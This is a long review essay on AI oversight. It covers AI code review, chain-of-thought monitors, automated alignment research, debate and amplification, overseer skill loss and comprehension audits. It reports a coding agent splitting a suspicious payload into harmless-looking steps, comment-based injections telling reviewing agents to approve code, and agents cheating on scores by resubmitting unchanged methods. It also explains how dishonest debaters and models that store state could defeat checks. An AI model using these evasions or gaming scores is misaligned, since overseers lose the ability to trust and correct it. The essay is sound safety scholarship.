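Supporters of AI judges also want to use them on finished work. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents have made mandatory human code review unnecessary. He claims that agents can meet every stated goal of review at lower cost and higher throughput, and that requiring people to review agent-written code is a dead end.

To support the claim about goals, he cites research at Microsoft which found that human reviewers mostly comment on style and minor improvements and rarely catch deep errors in logic. Yet developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. An agent can read the whole file, its tests and its history, and fix faults as well as describe them.

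His objection to the mixed arrangement is that people can't properly check long, plausible code by reading it. They approve it because it looks right and the tests pass, and the queue grows as agents write more. Records from He and colleagues' company fit this fairly well, since reviewers there gave more silent approvals as their load grew.

Monperrus would keep human reviewers for high-risk changes, new architectural choices, regulated code for which a named person must bear legal responsibility, and any change that the reviewing agents flag as uncertain. He accepts that agents can't judge a change when its correctness depends on requirements they haven't seen. He considers an agent's approval sufficient for routine features, bug fixes and updates.

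He argues from existing research rather than a new experiment, and some of the evidence supports his conclusion only loosely. He relies partly on SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests agents on fixing reported problems in real software. Fixing a fault that someone has already described is a different skill from finding an unreported one in a colleague's change. He also names team awareness as one of the four goals of review, but never separately argues that agents can provide it. He concedes that teams may lose the informal conversations through which people learn how a system works, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to compensate.

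Monperrus accepts that a model may overlook the kinds of security flaw it tends to write, and he proposes specialised models for security review. To catch more defects in general, he proposes that several independent agents, possibly built on different models, must agree before a change goes through, though this helps only if they tend to miss different things. An attacker can also hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code itself, for example in a comment that tells it to approve the change. Human reviewers don't have this weakness, and Monperrus offers no complete answer to it.

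### Models that monitor agents

An AI agent needs supervision while it acts, and a model can read far more than a person can. A model used as a monitor can read the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

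Monitoring also works better with the whole history. IT Brief Australia describes a case at OpenAI in which a coding agent split the work of building a suspicious payload into small steps, so that no single step looked obviously wrong. A reviewer who approves one action at a time could easily miss this. OpenAI's monitor reads the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use.

OpenAI aims to have monitors cover all work in which its most capable models use tools. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than the model before it.

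Developers can reduce the cost of monitoring everything by using a cheap check to decide where to run an expensive one. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which check a model's outputs for policy violations. These once added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut that to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and the full analysis only on the small share that looks risky. If, for example, the light check added 0.5% and flagged 2% of the traffic, the full analysis would add roughly another 0.5%. The weak point is the light check, because any violation it fails to flag never gets the full analysis.

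People still have to deal with the alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.5% of the 20,000 actions that the hypothetical company's agents perform each hour, people would receive 100 false alarms an hour. At five minutes each, these would keep more than eight people constantly busy. That is far fewer than the 167 needed to read everything, but each alert may take expertise to assess. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example, a bank employee has to decide whether an agent's judgement about a client was defensible or discriminatory.

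OpenAI has partly dealt with slow human responses by making a pause the default when people are unsure about the most severe alerts. Its monitors page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. If the alert is among the most severe, the people on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI eventually wants the system to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

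### Models that devise the supervision

So far, people have designed the supervision methods that models carry out, but some researchers now give models part of the design work too. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that, with little human involvement, reduces safety failures such as political bias.

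The most detailed results come from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). The study covered ten ways in which models misbehave, such as deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (here, abandoning the truth to agree with a user). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the fault out of a small open model.

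An agent begins each round by reading a survey of earlier research and the results so far. It picks a method and writes a short paper explaining it before testing it. A monitoring model then reads the code and rejects any that uses test data or copies a stronger model's answers. If the code passes, the agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes, a separate program scores the outcome, and all five agents can see the result. The rounds continue for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving.

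The score for each benchmark is the share of the remaining gap that training closed:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.80 has closed half of its gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. If a method closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 4% on another, the ordinary average is 34% but the geometric mean is 16%. Any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

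The agents made progress on all ten faults but did not eliminate them. For each fault, their best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In two runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, the best methods closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours therefore cost about $960, excluding the hardware they trained on, while one researcher's full eight hours cost $1,200.

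Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a direct contest between the researchers and the agents. The researchers proposed their ideas once and could not improve them after seeing results, whereas the agents spent most of their time doing so. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of it is luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, which left the agents little to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the human ideas. Chen and colleagues think the results support a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

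The agents broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The agents, the monitor that approved the code, and the reviewer that confirmed suspected cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8, so the count includes only cheating that the model could catch in copies of itself.

In a further trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, so the score may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere. Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive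 further training on other tasks.

All of this depends on having a test that people trust. The same study also appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a more cautious title that makes this limit explicit. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that without such a test, agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then wrongly believe that their next model was safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to research without a trusted test, and they name scalable oversight itself as a problem that is hard to supervise.

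## The case for AI helpers that extend a human judge

Supporters of AI helpers want a person to judge an AI's work when there is no trusted test for it. In their designs, models reduce what the person has to read to a few decisive points, which she settles herself. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, an AI judge gives the verdict.

The main argument for keeping a human judge is that many tasks have no outside measure of success. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transport. Planners could wait ten years to see which design works better, but feedback that slow is useless for training a model. Until then, the better design is whichever one people would choose after weighing cost, usefulness and risks. The model therefore has to learn both the facts and how people weigh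 these things.

Suppose a model has written a hundred-page plan for moving an online shop's records to a new database while the shop stays open. Page 71 explains how to go back to the old database if the move fails. But a step on page 38 stops saving new orders to the old database, so going back would lose every order placed since that step. A reviewer with an hour to check the plan could easily miss this, because each page looks fine on its own.

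### Splitting the question: iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in this paper, the reviewer puts smaller questions to several copies of a model and combines their answers instead of reading the whole plan. She might first ask how the shop would recover from a failed move, and one copy answers that the shop would switch back to the old database. She then asks what the old database must contain for that to work, and another copy answers that it needs every order up to that moment. Finally, she asks whether anything stops orders from reaching the old database, and a copy points her to something on page 38 that does. After reading three short answers and perhaps one page, she knows the plan is unsafe.

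This works only if the copies can answer the small questions. Training starts with a model that answers at random, and it improves through four processes that run side by side:

1. A person answers questions with the model's help, and the system records every subquestion she asks and every conclusion she draws.
2. A second model learns to predict these decisions.
3. The second model takes the person's place and, together with copies of the first model, answers many more questions.
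4. The first model learns to give the resulting answers directly, without splitting the question.

At first the copies produce nonsense, so the person can answer only what she could have answered alone. The model learns to give those easy answers itself. She can then use the copies' answers to handle slightly harder questions, which the model also learns to answer directly. If every question splits into three and this happens five times, one direct answer replaces 3⁵ = 243 small ones. The team of copies doesn't need to be efficient. If ten copies with a coordinator do only 10% better than one copy, their answers are still worth learning from.

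The second process saves human time the way a reward model does in RLHF. Christiano and colleagues expected the second model to need relatively little data, because it only has to predict how a person splits questions and combines answers. They tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of splitting, depending on the task, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. However, a hand-written algorithm did the splitting in place of a person, so the experiments did not test whether people can split up real work like the database plan.

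Splitting the question poorly can hide the flaw. If the reviewer had asked whether each chapter was sound, every copy could truthfully have answered yes. She has to think of a question that connects page 38 with page 71. The finished model also answers without splitting the question, possibly by a completely different method, so nobody can look up the smaller answers behind its verdict. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with an extra safeguard, in which a person uses the model's help to inspect it at intervals during training.

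### Helpers for the person who rates: recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues set out recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). The person rates a finished plan, and her ratings train a reward model as in ordinary RLHF, but other models help her rate it. One helper might summarise the recovery procedure, and another might list which steps depend on which, which would show page 38 next to page 71.

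Producing such a list is much easier than writing the plan, and a person can check it by looking up a few entries. Developers can therefore train the helpers first, using ordinary human ratings, and then use them to help rate the planner's work. The trained planner can then help people rate something larger, such as a plan for all the shop's computer systems. Leike and colleagues give the example of a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take too long, so helpers summarise the plot, describe how the characters develop and check the grammar.

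The method assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it, and that each helper has a narrower task than the model it helps to rate. Judging often seems to be easier, since scientists routinely assess papers they would have struggled to write. But together the helpers must cover everything that matters. If none of them checks privacy, the planner can get top ratings for a plan that copies customers' addresses to an unprotected server. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose the list of things to check and another look for omissions.

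The person's share of the work also shrinks with each round. Leike and colleagues compare the arrangement to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people who report to her. The company can do work that no single person could evaluate, provided everyone in it is very competent. The head of the company has the final say, but she knows most of what happens only from reports.

### Two models that argue: debate

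In amplification, a person or her stand-in has to think of the right question. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives that job to a model with an incentive to find it. Two copies of a model, usually called Alice and Bob, are asked whether the plan is safe. Alice says yes and Bob says no. They take turns making short statements, and a person then picks the winner. The debate is zero-sum, so each does best by exposing the other's mistakes.

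Bob might claim that going back to the old database would lose orders. Alice replies that the old database holds every order. Bob answers that this is no longer true after the step on page 38, and the reviewer opens page 38 and checks one sentence. The reviewer might have sided with Alice before Bob's second reply, so the debate should end when one side has no further reply, not when the judge first feels sure.

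Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. Suppose Alice's case for the plan rests on ten claims, each of these rests on ten more, and so on for four levels. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each of the 10,000 claims at the bottom level would need about 83 hours. In a debate, the reviewer reads the top ten claims, Bob picks the one he thinks is false, and she reads the ten claims beneath it. Repeating this through all four levels, she reads 40 claims, which takes 20 minutes. A fifth level would multiply the number of bottom-level claims by ten, but she would read only ten more.

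The saving depends on which branch Bob picks. If he picks a sound one, the reviewer will find nothing wrong and learn very little about the other 9,990 or so final claims. Similarly, an amateur can learn something about which of two professional Go players is better by watching a single game, but only because both players are trying to win.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how few bits, or yes-or-no values, a judge has to read in principle. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the result of a calculation with a million elementary steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads about 20 bits to identify that step, and three more for its result and its two inputs. In general, a calculation of s steps requires her to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. But the proof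 assumes debaters of unlimited ability, and the number of bits doesn't measure human effort, since a person may need an hour to understand the one step she has to check.

Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts, so that a person doesn't have to judge every debate in training. Developers would show some debates to both the person and the model to measure how often they disagree. The predictor can be weaker than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. It then gives most of the verdicts, as in RLHF. This narrows the difference between AI helpers and AI judges, although the predictor is predicting a person's verdict on a small, checkable point.

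### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues also used complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to ask how much this help could extend a judge's abilities. They replace the human judge with a program limited to polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. Mathematicians use this limit as a rough definition of what a computer can do in practice.

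| Help for the judge | What she can settle | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Questions she can work out herself | P | Is this number prime? |
| One adviser | Questions with a solution she can check once she sees it | NP | Is there a round trip that visits every town on this map exactly once? |
| Two debaters | Questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE | Who wins a turn-limited game of Go if both sides play perfectly? |

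An adviser can prove that a round trip exists by showing it. But if there is none, the adviser has nothing to show, and the judge can't tell whether he failed to find a route or is hiding one. An opponent helps because he can attack what the first debater claims. With one statement each, Alice has a winning case if

there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge accepts Alice's answer.

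Each further pair of statements adds another "there is" and "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can answer any question in PSPACE. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

Counting primes shows how this works. There are 50,847,534 primes below one billion. Suppose Alice claims there is one more. The judge can't count them all, so she asks Alice for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to Alice's total, at least one of them must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half again. After about 30 halvings, Alice and Bob disagree about a single number, and the judge, who until then has only done additions, tests whether it is prime.

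In theory, amplification can answer the same questions as debate, since PSPACE also describes the questions that someone can answer by splitting them repeatedly to a polynomial depth. Leike and colleagues similarly compare recursive reward modelling to debate, with each added layer of helpers corresponding to another exchange.

These results assume optimal play, meaning both debaters always find the best available statement, however much computation that takes. They also assume the judge makes no mistakes about the claims she checks. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. Their practical case rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they accept that only experiments can show where this is true. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in experiments so far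 did worse with a single adviser than with two debaters when researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

Irving and colleagues list several reasons why a human judge may fall short of the ideal. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. They may be able to follow three statements at a time but not a hundred. Debate also has trouble with evidence that matters only in aggregate. The database plan might contain forty small risks that are acceptable individually but not together, so Bob can't win by pointing to any one of them. He could make Alice state the total risk and then challenge part of her sum. This works when risks simply add up, but Irving and colleagues aren't sure it works when people must weigh the evidence less formally.

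### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a more serious problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater makes an argument so large that it must contain a flaw, but neither side can find it.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob runs a quick standard test and finds that the number is not prime, so at least one of Alice's ten claims must be false. To identify a false claim, he would need to know roughly where a factor lies, but no known method can factor a well-chosen number of this size in a reasonable time. If only one of the ten claims is false at each level of the debate and Bob guesses, he has a one-in-ten chance of picking it each time. He would follow the false claim through four levels in only one debate out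 of 10,000.

In this case the judge could run the quick test herself, but most arguments about software plans or research have no such test. The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones can be long too. Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw in her argument is. Lying can therefore be easier than refuting a lie, even when Bob is as capable as Alice and knows she is wrong.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debate protocols for debaters with limited computing time. In these protocols, the debater who argues for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even if he can use only strategies that run within the time limit. This solves the problem when Bob can carry out the whole disputed calculation himself, because he can compare his steps with Alice's and point to the first difference. It doesn't help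 with the 600-digit number, where Alice has split the problem in a way that Bob can't check.

The same three researchers addressed that case in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now gives the probability that each is true instead of having to say which is false. He might give 90% for each of the ten ranges. To beat him, Alice has to show that one of these estimates is too high or too low, and she doesn't know where the factor is either. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), this lets an honest debater win with computing resources comparable to a dishonest one's, but only under stability assumptions, which roughly mean that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. A proof with 10,000 steps that all have to be right would fail this condition, because a 0.01%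 doubt about each step is barely noticeable but together these doubts leave only about a 37% chance that the proof is right.

### Protocols without an honest opponent

Debate also assumes that one of the two models argues for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this unrealistic and propose protocols with a single model, the prover, that nobody has to trust. Cryptographers have long known how a weak computer can check a strong one's work, but their methods require the whole calculation to be written out mathematically. Human judgement can't be written out this way, so the paper treats it as an oracle, something that answers questions but can't be inspected. Chen, Kalai and Xi try to ask it as few questions as possible.

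They show this is possible when the calculation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers change. If the prover reports a wrong result for a robust calculation, it must have misreported more than that share of the answers, and random checks will probably catch one. If at least 5% of the answers are wrong, 60 random checks have a less than 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of missing them all. The protocols must also prevent the prover from changing its answers once it knows which ones the person will check.

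Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, found a more efficient way to do this. The checker saves a copy of the model's state, asks one question, then restores the saved state before asking the next. The model can't fit its second answer to the first question because it has no record of being asked. In a trial on calculations with up to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) oracle calls, the checker needed a median of about 76. The checker was faster than repeating the calculation only when the calculation used more than about seven million calls. The oracle in this trial was also a small program that recognises handwritten digits, not a person.

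The guarantee disappears if the model can store information somewhere that the checker doesn't rewind. That is a serious limitation for agents, which often write files or send messages to other agents. Rewinding everything may be easier in training, where developers can control the whole environment.

Robustness is an even more demanding condition. Whether the database plan is safe depends on one sentence on page 38, so a single wrong answer out of 10,000 can change the verdict, and random checks would almost certainly miss it. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That reduces accidental mistakes, but if five people each judged all 10,000 claims, three wrong answers out of 50,000 could still make the majority wrong on the decisive claim. Debate suits this kind of question better because Bob's job is to find the one bad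 sentence.

A checker may also see things she shouldn't. For example, a debater could win the argument about lost orders by quoting real customers' records. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes how even honest debaters can disclose information in undesirable ways. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) offers a way to check a model's work without revealing the confidential data behind it.

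### Whether training finds the honest strategy

All these results show that a good strategy exists, but training still has to find it, as Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In their model, the debaters don't know in advance how the judge decides, and they have to work out the correct answers using only her verdict on each debate.

They found cases in which debaters who oppose each other can't learn the correct answers, while two cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters still raise counterarguments, but choose them to get useful information from the judge rather than to win. This is awkward for supporters of debate, who rely on opposition to keep the models honest. Irving and colleagues had considered and rejected rewarding both debaters for honest behaviour, because the two could agree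 on a consistent set of lies.

A judge's mistakes can also cause many more mistakes by the model. In ordinary learning from labels, the best methods bring the model's long-run error rate down to about the rate of wrong labels. Lechner and colleagues constructed debate problems for which this is impossible. If a learner with a perfect judge would make d mistakes in total, then k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. When d is large, a judge who is occasionally wrong could therefore produce a model that is often wrong. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown how common they are in practice, but they count against assuming that a human judge's small errors will average out.

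### How errors add up over repeated rounds

Amplification and recursive reward modelling both use the models from one round to help supervise the next. Leike and colleagues called it an important open question whether errors accumulate from round to round. Suppose each round has a 98% chance of preserving the judgement that people intended, independently of the others. The chance that ten rounds all do so is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. After 20 rounds it is about 67%. For a 98% chance of success after ten rounds, each round would need to be about 99.8% reliable.

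In Christiano and colleagues' amplification experiments, accuracy fell slightly with each further level of question splitting, because a correct answer to a harder question requires several correct answers to easier ones. They could measure the loss because their artificial tasks had known answers. If a helper that lists dependencies starts omitting one kind, the person who relies on it may give good ratings to plans that overlook the same kind. The planner learns from these ratings and then helps to rate the next model.

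Correcting errors after each round can keep them from building up. If a check caught half of the failures and developers repaired them, the chance of getting through ten rounds would rise from 82% to about 90%. If it caught nine out of ten, the chance would be about 98%. Leike and colleagues suggest using groups of models, or training models to look for and counteract mistakes. Either could help, but models that learned from the same earlier helpers may miss the same mistakes.

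A more reliable correction would come from outside the chain of models. Developers could mix in tasks with known answers, or have people fully check a random sample in every round, including the parts that helpers normally summarise for them. Christiano and colleagues already need some new human input during training, because the model's answers change and the prediction of how a person would respond to them goes out of date. Developers could also use real outcomes. For example, the shop could rehearse the move on a copy of its systems, place some test orders, switch back to the old database and see whether the orders are still there. This would reveal the flaw even if every helper had missed it. Helpers are most needed for tasks that can't be rehearsed, such as long-term policy advice, but mistakes on those tasks are also the hardest to correct.

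### Use in practice

These designs have had little visible use outside research. Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a frontier AI company using such scalable oversight protocols in production. Companies don't publish everything about how they train their models, so some may use these protocols without saying so. Bodkin and colleagues also wrote that they knew of no research on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output. *Debate is efficient with your time* does address how much a human judge has to read, but only in theory and not for the code and experiments that concern them.

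People at AI companies use models to help them read. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that people there had "really no choice" but to ask another copy of Astra to read or use the first copy's outputs. He thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Using a second copy saves human time much as the helpers in these designs do, but the arrangement he describes has no opponent with a reason to point out what the second copy missed.

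## The case for holding AI work to a pace people can follow

If people can't keep up with what AI systems produce, companies could also have the systems produce less or work more slowly. Supporters of this approach see the volume of output as a choice, while supporters of AI judges and AI helpers mostly take it as given and look for better ways to judge the output. Those who favor a slower pace argue that a person who approves something she doesn't understand isn't overseeing it, and Bodkin and colleagues call such approval "meaningless". They want the work to wait until someone responsible for it understands it.

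### What automation does to the person in charge

The argument is much older than AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, studied industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where a computer controlled the process. Designers who considered human operators unreliable automated as much as they could and left people the tasks they didn't know how to automate, usually watching for faults and taking over when one occurred.

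People who only watch an automated process lose the skills they need to take over. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly, while novices make it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only been watching may have become a novice again, yet has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Such an operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the process, which manual operators often got by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift.

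The people watching automated plants in 1983 had learned their trade by running plants manually, and Bainbridge also worried that their successors would not have that experience. Software teams may face the same problem once the developers who learned to program before coding agents retire.

Bainbridge also cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, no operator can check its decisions in real time. Bainbridge concluded that if people must monitor these decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient.

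She accepted that a failure that develops within seconds needs an automatic response. If no reliable one exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. For slower failures, she suggested that operators run the process manually for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice.

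### Agents that wear down their overseers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI systems weakens the attention, judgement and expertise people need to supervise them.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. AI companies can use people's approvals to evaluate and retrain their agents. Suppose a tired user approves a plan because it sounds confident and is easy to skim. If the company counts the approval as a success, training will produce more plans like it, and users will examine those even less carefully. They present this as a potential danger, not something they have observed.

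Several of their design changes would reduce the number of approval requests and make the remaining ones more useful. Developers would specify in advance what an agent may do without asking. The agent would finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes together instead of interrupting the user for each one. Before a consequential step, it would wait for her to verify the step explicitly. The interface could also ask her to record her own decision before showing the agent's recommendation, so the recommendation doesn't influence her.

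Reviewing work in batches could save a lot of time. The hypothetical company with 1,000 agents needed about 167 people to review 20,000 actions an hour one by one. If reviewers saw 50 related actions at a time and spent five minutes on each batch, about 33 people would be enough. But the agent has already acted by the time a reviewer sees the batch. This is fine for edits to a draft, which the reviewer can reject, but not for emails already sent to customers.

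Employers would have to change working practices too. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice at doing the underlying work without AI. Reviewers should not benefit from approving an agent's work, and employers should not reward them for volume. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output, and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training.

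Planted errors have drawbacks, however. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge their performance.

Critics reply that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't do it. Mitchell and colleagues draw much of the evidence for their proposals from older kinds of automation, and they call for more research on agents.

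### What developers learn when an assistant writes the code

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI assistance affects the skills people need to supervise it. They recruited 52 developers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each developer had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

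According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, developers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. In the paper, the difference is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. If the assistant made no difference to learning, a gap at least this large would appear in about 1% of such experiments. Developers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this could easily be due to chance.

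The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill people need to review AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without the assistant learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

The researchers also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. The four developers who had it write everything were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, but scored only 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had the assistant write the code and then help them understand it took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups are tiny. The developers also chose how to use the assistant, so those who scored well may have been more curious or more able.

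This experiment supports only part of Bainbridge's argument. It measured how well people learned something new, not whether they lost a skill they already had, and the quiz came right after the tasks. It also didn't test whether the developers who scored low would miss more faults in an agent's work. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, since users don't even have to think about what to ask, but they didn't test this.

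Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took proctored tests. Access to an assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations.

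The results varied with how people used the assistant. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In the larger set of trials, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. These comparisons have the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's, because people chose how to use the assistant. Still, they suggest that people can use AI without losing their understanding if they use some of the time they save to ask questions, which employers discourage when they push for maximum speed.

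### Comprehension audits

An employer can find out whether its developers understand what they build by questioning them. Bodkin and colleagues propose to do this at AI companies through comprehension audits, which resemble the oral examination in which a doctoral student defends a thesis. Suppose a team has agents test 300 variations of a training method and then adopts the best one. An audit would have five steps:

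1. **Selection.** Auditors, preferably from outside the company, follow its research and choose a piece of work to examine. They choose some at random, and others because the work is important or seems to have had little human review.
2. **Preparation.** The auditors study the code, the experiments and the records of decisions before they tell the team. They then schedule a meeting at short notice, so that the team can't learn the material just for the audit.
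3. **Examination.** For up to about 90 minutes, the auditors ask what the new method does, why the team chose it, how it can fail and what the experiments found. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or to produce answers.
4. **Grading.** The team gets a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. No one has to know everything, but at least one person must be able to answer for each important aspect. A single critical gap is enough for a failure.
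5. **Consequences.** After a failure, the company pauses the release of every system that depends on the work, including releases for internal use. The pause lasts until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem, and an appeal does not suspend it. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything.

The auditors look for evidence that the team understood the work when it was approved, not only at the meeting. They don't expect anyone to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the industry generally understands. The audits make it risky for a team to produce more than it can explain, though they set no limit on speed.

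Because auditors can examine only a sample, they need to know how many audits to carry out. Let f be the share of work that would fail an audit. One randomly chosen piece of work passes with probability 1 − f, so n pieces all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. If the auditors want at least a probability P of finding a failure, they need

(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 1 − P

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − f), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

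n ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

If 25% of the work would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding a failure, the formula gives 4.605 / 0.2877 = 16.01, so they need 17 audits. If only 5% would fail, they need 90. Bodkin and colleagues expect two auditors to complete about two audits a week, so 17 would take about nine weeks and 90 would take most of a year. To find rarer failures sooner, auditors would have to look for warning signs instead of choosing work at random.

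The formula assumes that auditors choose work at random and that the results are independent. Several pieces of work by the same team will probably have similar results, so auditing them all provides less information. The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 60% of failures, the share of audits that found one would fall from 25% to 15%, and they would need 29 audits instead of 17.

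Nobody has piloted comprehension audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month trial with at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. That estimate excludes the time to train the auditors and set up their access. It also excludes the time teams would need to understand their work well enough to pass, which may be the main burden. If nobody failed, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy. Auditors may also hesitate to fail a company that pays them or gives them access for their research.

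### The 2026 calls to pace AI development

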